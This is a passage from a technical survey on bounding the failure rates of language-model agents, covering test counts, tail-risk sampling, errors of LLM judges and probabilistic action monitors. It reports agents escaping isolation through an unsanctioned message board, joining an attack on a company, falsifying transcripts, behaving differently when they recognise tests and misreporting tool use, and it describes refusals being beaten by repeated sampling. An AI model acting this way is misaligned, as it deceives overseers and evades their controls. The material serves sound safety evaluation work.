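To rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3 divided by that rate in runs without a failure. Thirty such runs rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 runs, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Good agents also often fail these tests. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 runs, and an agent that fails in 0.5% of runs has only a 22% chance of completing them all without a failure.

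Low rates of harmful answers matter when a model answers many requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

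They then used importance sampling to estimate such probabilities with less work. The method samples from a second model, called the proposal, which produces harmful answers more often. Here the proposal was the original model with its internal activations shifted towards harmful behaviour. To correct for the higher rate of harmful answers, the method weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples.

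Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.0001, the proposal gives one with probability 0.2, and every harmful answer has the same weight, 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples from the proposal are then harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, whereas 500 samples from the original model would most likely include no harmful answers. In the experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

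The weights are rarely so even. Suppose half of the harmful probability, 0.00005, comes from a style of answer that the proposal produces with probability only 0.00001. Each such answer has a weight of 5. About 199 out of 200 batches of 500 samples contain none, so the estimate is usually only half the true value. The remaining batches overestimate the risk about a hundredfold. The method is still correct on average, but a tester who runs it once will probably get a figure that is too low and see no sign that anything is missing. An importance-sampling estimate is therefore weaker evidence for an upper bound than a Clopper-Pearson interval from ordinary runs.

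Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching back to the original model after the first part of the answer. They also compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and most agreed closely, but this check doesn't work for probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. The method also needs the probability of each answer under both models, so it can't be used with services that return only text. Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of a request, and rewording it, even with no intent to provoke the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

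### When a learned chain is worth its assumptions

Counting whole runs is usually better for estimating the overall failure rate, and the difference is especially clear with long loops. The earlier agent has a 0.001 chance of failing and a 0.001 chance of finishing at each step. A log of 40 runs would contain about 20,000 steps, with 20 failures and 20 completions. The intervals for the two probabilities would each run from about 0.0005 to 0.0015. The interval model allows the highest failure probability to be combined with the lowest completion probability, and vice versa, so it puts the overall risk between 0.25 and 0.75. The same 20 failures in 40 runs give a narrower Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.34 to 0.66.

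A chain can give a tighter estimate than testing whole runs when a failure requires several mistakes in a row, none of them rare. Suppose an agent causes damage only if it makes four consecutive mistakes, each with probability 0.1, for an overall probability of 0.0001. A tester would most likely see no failure in 4,000 whole runs, which supports only the conclusion that the rate is below 0.00075. If the tester can start the agent at each of the four stages and run 1,000 short tests per stage, about 100 tests at each stage will show the mistake. With the permitted error divided among the stages, the estimated range is about 0.078 to 0.126 for each probability and about 0.00004 to 0.00025 for their product.

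That upper bound is three times lower, and the short tests show that the risk is not zero. But the product is valid only if an agent placed at the third stage behaves like one that has just made two mistakes on its own. A language model that reads its own earlier errors may become more careful or may carry on in the same way. The tester can check this by starting the short tests from saved conversations in which the agent actually made the earlier mistakes, provided there are enough of these conversations to represent the different ways an agent can reach that stage.

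## Errors in deciding which outputs count as failures

Before counting failures, a tester has to label which outputs are failures. A model checker takes these labels as given, so a wrong label makes its result wrong even if its calculations are exact. It is easy to check from an agent's log whether it deleted a file, but testers often rely on a classifier or another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, biased or correct.

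### From parsers to language-model judges

Labels are most reliable when a program can check the exact requirement. A parser can check whether a text follows a format, and a search of the log can check whether "ask" came before "delete". Such a program may have a bug, but there is no error rate to estimate. Labels from external tools that specialists accept are slightly less reliable. For example, the chemistry program that sorted generated molecules into valid and invalid ones did so by its own rules, so "valid" means only that a molecule satisfied those rules.

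Learned scores are even less reliable. A toxicity classifier returns a number, and the engineer has to choose a cut-off for failure. LLMCHECKER, the program by Gross and colleagues, accepts many such scoring methods. Changing the classifier or the cut-off can change the probability computed for the same chain. A language-model judge reads the output and written instructions and returns a verdict. It can assess almost anything, but its errors depend on the instructions, the subject and the model that wrote the output.

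### Correcting a measured failure rate

Suppose a judge flags 5% of an agent's outputs as failures. People have labelled a separate calibration set, on which the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good outputs. The flagged outputs are a mixture of caught failures and false alarms, so if the true failure rate is θ,

0.05 = 0.90θ + 0.03(1 − θ),

which gives θ = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 0.023. Among 10,000 outputs, there would be about 230 failures, of which the judge flags 207, and 9,770 good outputs, of which it flags 293. More than half of its flags are wrong because good outputs are so much more common. In general,

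true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on medical screening and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the calibration set contains 100 failures and 100 good outputs, the 95% interval for the example runs from 0 to 0.054. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from three mistakes in 100 good outputs. With 1,000 good outputs, the interval narrows to about 0.009 to 0.036.

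*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a test. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 0.05 would have a flagged rate of 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.05 = 0.0735. Showing that the true rate is below 0.05 therefore requires a flagged rate below 0.0735 by a margin that covers the sampling error. The cut-off for the flagged rate is about 0.046 with the smaller calibration set and 0.064 with the larger one, so the agent passes only with the larger set.

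A judge doesn't always save human work. If people labelled 1,100 randomly chosen outputs of this agent and ignored the judge, the margin of error would be about ±0.009, compared with ±0.013 when the judge is calibrated on 1,100 labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

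### Label errors inside a chain

The correction works for an average over many outputs, but in a chain for one prompt, a few outputs may have most of the probability. In the three-token example, runs that start with "delete" account for 0.10 of the 0.16 probability of failure. If the judge misses them, the computed probability falls to 0.06, and knowing that the judge misses 10% of failures on average isn't enough to correct it. But a person can check the labels of the most probable outputs.

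Errors also accumulate when a judge labels every state along a run. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe states and its mistakes are independent, the effect is the same as the 3% risk per step in the earlier 20-step example, and a harmless agent gets a 0.46 probability of "eventually harmful". If the judge repeats the same mistake throughout a run, the probability is only 0.03. An engineer correcting such a result should calibrate the judge on whole runs.

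When a classifier's output affects what the system does next, the classifier's errors belong in the transition probabilities. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this in PRISM for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. When the aircraft is on the centre line, the neural network classifies its position correctly with probability 0.842, places it to one side with probability 0.148, and places it to the other with probability 0.01. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses separate error probabilities for each scenario, and *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) builds on interval models to allow for uncertainty about perception.

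The original file agent could have a guard that blocks 90% of its unconfirmed deletions and mistakenly blocks 3% of its confirmation requests. If a block ends the run, the probability of deletion falls from 0.0217 to 0.0022, and the guard wrongly stops about 2.9% of runs.

### When the judge's error rates change

Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the failure rate differs from the calibration set's, as long as the judge's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. But these rates can change from one agent to another. Suppose the judge again flags 5% of outputs, but its false-alarm rate on a new agent is 1% instead of 3%. The true failure rate is then 0.045, nearly twice the corrected figure of 0.023. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the true rate would be 0. The judge flags 5% of outputs in all three cases, so only new human labels can distinguish them.

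Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured such a change on MMLU-Pro exam questions. He measures a judge's quality by J, the denominator in the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. A low J magnifies calibration errors. If the assumed false-alarm rate is wrong by 0.01, the corrected failure rate can be wrong by about 0.01 when J is 0.87, and by more than 0.05 when J is 0.18. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using one model's calibration for both led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

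Some errors arise because language models used as judges make the same mistakes as the models they assess. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers that they would also have given. They therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrate more accurate ones.

Attacks on a model's safety training can change the error rates even more. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared established safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, so these figures don't describe accuracy on ordinary outputs. The paper also notes that some attacks favour the judge's mistakes, because they generate up to 10,000 answers to one request and keep the one a judge rates most harmful. If a judge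 has a 3% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, independently of the others, there is a 95% chance that it flags at least one of 100 such answers. A program that searches a prefix tree for harmful outputs can have the same problem, so a person should check the examples it returns.

The human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the calibration then measures agreement with the annotator, which may differ from accuracy. A further correction can be made if the annotator's error rates are known and the annotator and the judge err independently.

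### How accurate recent judges are

In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, Claude Opus 5.5's safety labels matched manually checked ones in 269 of 300 cases, or 89.7%. With disagreement in 10.3% of cases, the flagged rate can differ from the true failure rate in that sample by up to 10.3 percentage points. That error is too large for checking a requirement that the failure probability be at most 0.05. Even high agreement can be uninformative when failures are rare. If 2.3% of outputs are failures, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the human labels 97.7% of the time.

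*CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write code-analysis tools, gives enough detail to separate false positives from false negatives. Its judge matched the majority verdict of three annotators on 556 of 600 decisions. It gave a positive verdict in 311 of the 332 cases where the majority did (93.7%) and in 23 of the other 268 (8.6%). This false-positive rate ranged from 3% to 19% across six groups of 100 decisions. The groups are small, but the variation suggests that an engineer should calibrate the judge separately for each kind of decision.

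Judges also differ in whether they flag too many outputs or too few. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) audited Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, as a judge of agents with memory. It caught 95% to 100% of violations, but only 50% to 69% of its flags were correct, so the flagged rate was too high. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which concerns human rights, the judges Grok, Gemini and Fanar had more missed violations than false flags, so their flagged rates were too low. ChatGPT had more false flags than missed violations, so its flagged rate was too high.

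Some categories are much harder to label than others. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared a judge with one human rater. The two agreed on 35 of the 38 answers that the rater classed as complying with the request, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater classed as safe help.

### Adding more judges

Many evaluations use several judges and take a majority vote. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three open-weight judges all gave the same label to only about 22% of some 280,000 answers. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, one judge given three versions of its instructions produced the same label under all three 75.1% of the time. One model may repeat the same mistake under every version, so the higher agreement isn't evidence of greater accuracy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across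 Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) measures consistency without human labels, which can reveal unreliable judges but can't show whether consistent judges are correct.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Their average accuracy was 0.92 on the benchmark RewardBench but only 0.71 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. On RewardBench, they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts n judges with average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

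n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

This figure measures how much averaging the judges' verdicts reduces random variation. It doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote, which on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.68, slightly below the average accuracy of a single judge.

Larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that the votes of 32 models judging the logical relationship between sentences were worth only about two independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language-model judges and a different type of grading model. An engineer therefore can't assume that judges from different companies or with different designs make independent mistakes.

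### Bounds that hold for any correlation

Suppose an agent's messages pass through two detectors, each of which misses 5% of policy violations. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of violations get past both detectors. If they always miss the same violations, 5% get past both. If their errors are as strongly correlated as those of the three judges on RewardBench (a correlation of 0.56), the figure is 0.05² + 0.56 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 2.9%.

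Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, compute an upper bound on the probability of a policy violation. The bound holds whatever the correlation. Their monitor intercepts each action before the agent carries it out and blocks it if the bound is too high.

In their example, an agent redacts the file a.txt, combines it with b.txt and sends the result outside the company. The probability that a.txt contains sensitive data is 0.9, the probability for b.txt is 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. The outgoing file is sensitive if a.txt is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if b.txt is sensitive. The monitor expresses these rules in Datalog, a logic programming language, and derives an optimisation problem from them. Let x be one complete assignment of "true" or "false" to all the facts, and μ(x) its unknown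 probability:

```
maximise    the sum of μ(x) over all x in which the outgoing file is sensitive
subject to  μ(x) = 0 for every x that breaks a rule
            lower bound ≤ probability of each input fact ≤ upper bound
            μ(x) ≥ 0 for every x, and all μ(x) add up to 1
```

This is a linear program whose solution here is 0.30. In the worst case, redaction fails only when a.txt is sensitive and b.txt is not. These failures contribute 0.1 to the risk, and the cases where b.txt is sensitive contribute a separate 0.2. Assuming independence would give 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. If the company blocks actions with a risk of 0.30 or more, the monitor blocks this one, but a monitor that assumes independence allows it.

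The number of assignments doubles with every additional fact, so the exact calculation is too slow for long runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a relaxation that keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, arranged in a matrix. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, a condition that the pairwise probabilities of any real distribution satisfy. Every distribution allowed in the exact problem gives an allowed matrix, but some allowed matrices correspond to no real distribution, so the relaxed maximum is either equal to the exact one or higher. The monitor may therefore block an action unnecessarily, but it never allows one that the exact calculation would block. Engineers can tighten the bound by adding constraints for facts they know to be independent, or positively or negatively correlated.

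### The price in blocked actions

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from InterCode-NL2Bash, 377 agent runs from ATBench and six analyses of security leaks in compiled cryptographic software. For the two agent benchmarks, they generated the classifier and redaction probabilities at random and excluded tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules. They counted an action as a violation if its exact worst-case risk exceeded the chosen limit, whether or not data would actually have leaked.

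By this standard, the relaxed method caught every violation at risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. It blocked actions unnecessarily only on ATBench at the 0.8 limit, where 1.7% of its blocks were unnecessary. It took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on the agent tasks, much less than Praline, an earlier program for correlated inputs. On the cryptographic software, it was slower than Praline.

A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% of violations in the shell tasks at the 0.2 limit, mainly because it drew each input probability from within its range, while the worst case uses the upper end. In a later test, the simulation still assumed independence but used the upper end, and it caught 96% of violations at the 0.2 limit and 83% at 0.5. Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. When all the input files were positively correlated, only 61% of the simulation's blocks at the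 0.2 limit were justified, compared with 98% for the relaxed method.

The 1.7% figure greatly understates how much blocking disrupts legitimate work. In the redaction example, the outgoing file is harmless with probability at least 0.70, even in the worst case. If the input probabilities are right, at least 70% of blocks in that situation stop a legitimate action. The tests don't count these blocks as mistakes, and they don't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete.

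Long runs make the problem worse. If an agent combines 20 files that each have a 0.05 probability of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 1, compared with 0.64 if the files are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 1 on long runs even when every input probability is small, and a monitor would then block every such action.

The bound also depends on the input probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing each tool and using a Clopper-Pearson interval for its failure rate, but they assume that an attacker can't change that rate. This assumption is false if attackers have learned to fool a detector, and allowing for every correlation doesn't correct the resulting error.

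Two detectors that each miss 5% of violations could both miss the same 5%, so adding the second doesn't lower the guaranteed limit on the joint miss rate. To claim a lower rate, the engineer has to test both detectors on the same violations. If each of 1,000 independently chosen violations is caught by at least one detector, the joint miss rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, for violations like those in the test.

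## What a verified probability says about a deployed system

A model checker's result concerns a model, whereas users and regulators care about how often the deployed system fails. Getting from "the model fails with probability at most p" to "the deployed system fails in at most a share p of its runs" takes five premises:

1. The model covers everything the system can do.
2. The true transition probabilities lie within the stated ranges.
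3. The labels are right.
4. The deployed inputs match the modelled ones.
5. The system has not changed since the verification.

If all five hold, the conclusion follows by averaging. Let D(x) be the share of runs that start with input x, and f(x) the probability that such a run fails. The expected share of failed runs is

sum over all inputs x of D(x) × f(x),

which can't exceed p if no f(x) does.

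If a premise does not hold in a share u of runs, the verified failure probability p still gives a bound. The expected share of failures is at most p + u, even if all of those runs fail. With p = 0.001 and u = 0.02, the bound is 0.021. Reducing p tenfold would lower it only to 0.0201, so an engineer should reduce u first.

### Behaviour outside the model

Coverage is hard to establish because the people building a model may not think of every action the system could take. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark, each meant to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.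 A Markov chain of one isolated agent would have had no state for having read another agent's message, so even an exact calculation would have left these runs out.

The best way to handle departures from the model is to count every one as a failure. For a truncated chain, this means counting the residual mass as failure. For an agent, a monitor can compare each logged move with the moves the model allows and mark the run as failed at the first move outside that set. The share of runs marked this way estimates u.

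This works only if the log is accurate. Wijk and colleagues report that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, although only on a small scale. The log should therefore come from something the agent can't alter, such as a separate machine that records network traffic.

### Shifting averages and shared labels

A range estimated from a log can become incorrect even if the agent stays the same, because the probabilities of a merged state are averages over the mix of situations in the log. Suppose the file agent deletes without asking with probability 0.02 after an ordinary request and 0.10 after a terse one, and the log gave a range of 0.01 to 0.04 for deletion. If more than a quarter of requests are terse, the average rises above 0.04. The engineer can split the state by the wording of the request, or leave the wording as an open choice in an interval model. Neither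 helps with a difference that nobody has noticed, so the engineer also needs to check the ranges against new logs.

Comparing failure rates in tests and production may not reveal label errors. If the same judge labels both sets of outputs and misses the same kind of failure in each, the two rates will match but both will be too low. People therefore have to label a random sample of deployed outputs, including some that the judge passed.

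### Do the deployed inputs match?

Testers who write their own prompts learn how often the system fails on those prompts, which may differ from what users send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) instead took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language-model judge then labelled the replies. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the post-release rates.

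OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. Of the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least that factor and a comparison was possible, simulating deployment correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, and a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7. However, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed.

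The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. If the requirement had been at most 5 per 100,000, the model would have met it in the forecast before release and violated it afterwards. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and the real environment. Changes in what users wrote would, on their own, have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

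An engineer could combine this method with model checking by building a chain for each sampled conversation and reporting how much of the population the chains cover. The sample would have to be large, since OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Outsiders can't access the company's traffic, but Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

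Agents are harder to simulate because every tool result becomes part of the input. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, then showed another model one real and one simulated run and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the imitator had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

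Past traffic can't represent an attacker who studies the system and adapts, so the engineer has to treat an attacker's input as an open choice and report the maximum probability.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Suppose an agent deletes a file without asking with probability 0.02 when it classifies a prompt as a test and 0.10 otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, the deletion rate measured in testing is about 0.021. If it misclassifies 5% of real requests as tests, the rate in deployment is 0.096.

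The recognition rates in this example are realistic. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. The share it classified as tests was 98.9% to 100% for records from six groups of conventional tests, 5.4% for real traffic and 5.1% for replayed conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguishes the ability to recognise tests from the tendency to act on that recognition, which is harder to measure. There is some evidence of this tendency. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 26.8% of samples from tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations, and in tests of this kind a judge more often found that such reasoning had affected the model's decisions.

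Checking for such remarks can't rule out the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them to measure test awareness but notes that their absence is no evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

If a test contains exactly the same tokens as a deployed conversation, the model's next-token probabilities are the same apart from small numerical differences. A model that recognises a test can therefore distort the result only if the test differs from the deployed input. Replaying real conversations removes most of this difference at the start of a run, and realistic tool results reduce it later.

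This reply is weakest for the most serious risks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of them arise only in high-stakes tasks that people are probably not yet using the models for. There are no real conversations to replay, and the model may recognise from the task that it is being tested.

### Changes after the verification

The last premise can fail even when no new model is announced. Williams and colleagues compared weekly misbehaviour rates within each deployment. For the typical category, the rates varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next. The researchers caution that updates to the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) and other adjustments may explain part of this variation. But a new system prompt also breaks the premise, because it changes the input to every conversation.

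A provider can keep the weights, system prompt and decoding settings fixed, and repeat the verification whenever one of them changes. Monitoring can catch other changes if there is enough traffic. If a failure rate doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a service with a million runs a day will have about 200 failures a day instead of 100. A service with 1,000 runs a day will have about six a month instead of three, and the provider may take many months to notice.

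### Three probabilities in one guarantee

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, assess separately how well the ranges were estimated, how often the system fails and whether a new environment resembles the old one. A single number can't express all three. They study machines that estimate their position from sensor data, such as camera images. The control rule and the laws of motion are known, so only the errors in the position estimates have to be estimated from data.

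The first step divides the possible positions into small tiles. At each tile, the researchers collect position estimates and compute Clopper-Pearson intervals for the probabilities of the different errors. This gives an interval MDP that should contain the real system with confidence 1 − α. A model checker then finds the lowest probability of a safe run that the interval MDP allows, written 1 − β. Together, these two steps give a nested guarantee:

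probability over data sets [ probability that a run is safe ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the system is unsafe in at most 1% of runs, unless the data are among the 5% of data sets that give a wrong model.

The third step deals with a new environment, such as one with worse light. For each tile, the researchers start with a uniform prior over the error probabilities, update it with data from the new environment, and calculate how much of the posterior lies within the old intervals. If the posterior probability that the whole new system fits the interval MDP is at least 1 − γ, then the bound 1 − β holds in the new environment with probability at least 1 − γ. Here γ is a degree of belief and depends on the prior.

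An engineer who accepts the prior can say that the next run in the new environment is unsafe with probability at most β + γ. This bound no longer depends directly on α, because it requires only that the new probabilities lie within the intervals, however the intervals were obtained. A smaller α still affects it indirectly by widening the intervals, which lowers the verified probability of safety but makes the new probabilities more likely to lie within them.

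The file agent illustrates the third step. This example uses a range of 0.01 to 0.04 for the probability of deletion and a uniform prior. If the new log has 20 deletions in 1,000 decisions, the posterior probability that the new rate lies in the range is above 99%. With no deletions in 20 decisions, it is only 39%, because there is so little data. With no deletions in 1,000 decisions, it is below 0.01%, because the new rate is almost certainly under 0.01. The check would then reject the environment because its deletion rate is too low. An engineer who wants only an upper bound on failures should drop the lower end of the range before checking.

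### What the experiments establish

Peper and colleagues first simulated an agent that has to get close to a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates at each. With α = 0.05, the verified probability of success was 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from a starting point near the target.

They then tested 14 environments. In four with the original sensor noise, every run succeeded, and the typical tile had a posterior probability of 0.65 to 0.78 of fitting the model. In the other ten, which had a large bias in the estimates, the success rate was between 0.025 and 0.505, and the typical tile's probability was 0. The check separated the two groups perfectly, but a tester could have done the same by counting successful runs. The researchers left out environments with smaller shifts, where an engineer would most need the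 check, because they could not classify them with confidence.

In the second experiment, a neural network estimates a car's position from noisy images, and the car has to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. The verified probability of success was 0.9991 from each of the two starting points the researchers name. Both points are so close to the top that the car needs only three or four steps to reach it at its initial speed.

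The figures for the typical tile are medians, but the theorem requires every tile to fit. Because the method updates each tile separately, the probabilities multiply. With 100 tiles at 0.78 each, the probability that all of them fit would be about 2 in 100 billion. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data would otherwise dominate the result. The median is therefore a sensible warning signal for a changed environment, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

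The first step has a similar gap. The published procedure divides α among the possible estimates at one tile, but not among the tiles. With α = 0.05 and 576 tiles, as many as 29 tiles could be expected to have a wrong interval, so the 95% confidence would not hold for the model as a whole.

### Nested guarantees for language models

For a language-model agent, the unknown part would be the agent's choice of action, and the known part would be what its tools do. This division fits an agent that moves files better than one that negotiates with customers, because the customers' replies are also unknown.

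A tile is also a much better state than a summary of a conversation. Peper and colleagues could place the car at any position and take 100 pictures. An engineer can restart a language model from a saved conversation as often as needed, but two conversations with the same summary may lead to different behaviour. The engineer would therefore have to sample many conversations for each state, in the proportions that occur in use, and test whether the next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one.

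The confidence calculation would need to cover all states together, dividing α among them and using a joint posterior for the new environment. If runs almost never reach a state, it could count towards u instead of needing its own interval. Peper and colleagues similarly suggest that future work concentrate validation on the states that carry the most probability.

Finally, their method assumes that the new data are independent draws from one fixed environment. This might hold for a while with new customers or a new language, but it would not hold with attackers who change their approach after each attempt. A posterior based on last month's log would therefore not apply to those attackers.

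### The same average, different prompts

Even a correct failure rate does not determine how failures are distributed across prompts. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of runs, and a reliable checker detects each failure and starts one independent retry. If every prompt has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, the retry lowers the failure rate to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the failure rate stays at 1%.

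In general, the share of failures left after one retry is

(average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across prompts.

If 2% of prompts fail half the time and the others never fail, the average failure rate is again 1%, but retrying once after a failure only lowers it to 0.5%. An engineer who knows only the average can't tell which of these cases applies.

The distribution of success rates also determines how much further retries help. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. On each problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially, but the average over problems shrinks much more slowly because the hardest problems remain unsolved long after the others. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average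 chance that ten attempts all fail is 1/11, or about 9%. If every problem had a success rate of 0.5, it would be about 0.1%.

The same reasoning applies to an attacker, for whom a harmful answer is a success. If every request has a 1% chance of a harmful answer, an attacker who sends one request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. If 1% of requests always give a harmful answer and the others never do, repeating a request doesn't improve the attacker's chances, but sending 100 different requests chosen at random again gives a 63% chance. A developer who limits retries would stop the first attack but not the second.

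Schaeffer and colleagues found one exception to the slow average, Llama 3 8B. Repeated attempts got past its refusals on every request within the sampling budget, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the average.

### Small probabilities and many runs

Even with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per run, a million runs will contain 100 failures on average. If the runs are independent, the number will be between 80 and 120 about 95% of the time.

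If the runs depend on each other but each still fails with probability 10⁻⁴, the average number of failures is still 100, though the actual number may be very different. Suppose the million runs consist of 1,000 groups of 1,000, and the runs in a group either all fail or all succeed. There is then about a 90% chance of no failures and a 10% chance of at least 1,000. Tests on a few groups would almost certainly find no failures. A shared software update or a poisoned web page that many agents read could produce this pattern.

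Communication between agents can also raise the failure probability itself. Of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues found active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% quickly joined in. Together, the agents also reached goals that the investigators thought even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A model used to bound this risk has to include the whole group and the channels between its members, and the number of states grows very quickly with group size.

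A larger number of prompts also brings rarer and worse prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each prompt is to produce a given harmful behaviour. They distinguish the risk of the worst prompt from the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

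With 100,000 prompts that each have a probability of 10⁻⁵, the worst prompt looks harmless, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

They use a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompts in a large deployment will be. In their data, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest risk shrinks toward zero by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻⁵. The exponent goes from −6 to −5, so it shrinks by a sixth at each step. The next two exponents are about −4.17 and −3.47, so the riskiest 0.001% of prompts would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ or more, over 300 times the level at the 1% mark.

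When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of the worst prompt among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to test further, but they are far too loose to serve as a verified bound. Each forecast depends on the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Across all the settings tried for these instructions, about a third of the forecasts were too low. The researchers also assumed that deployed prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which leaves out attackers who adapt.

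### How to state a result

A result is useful to somebody else only if it names the conditions under which it holds. For the file agent with estimated probabilities, a complete statement could read:

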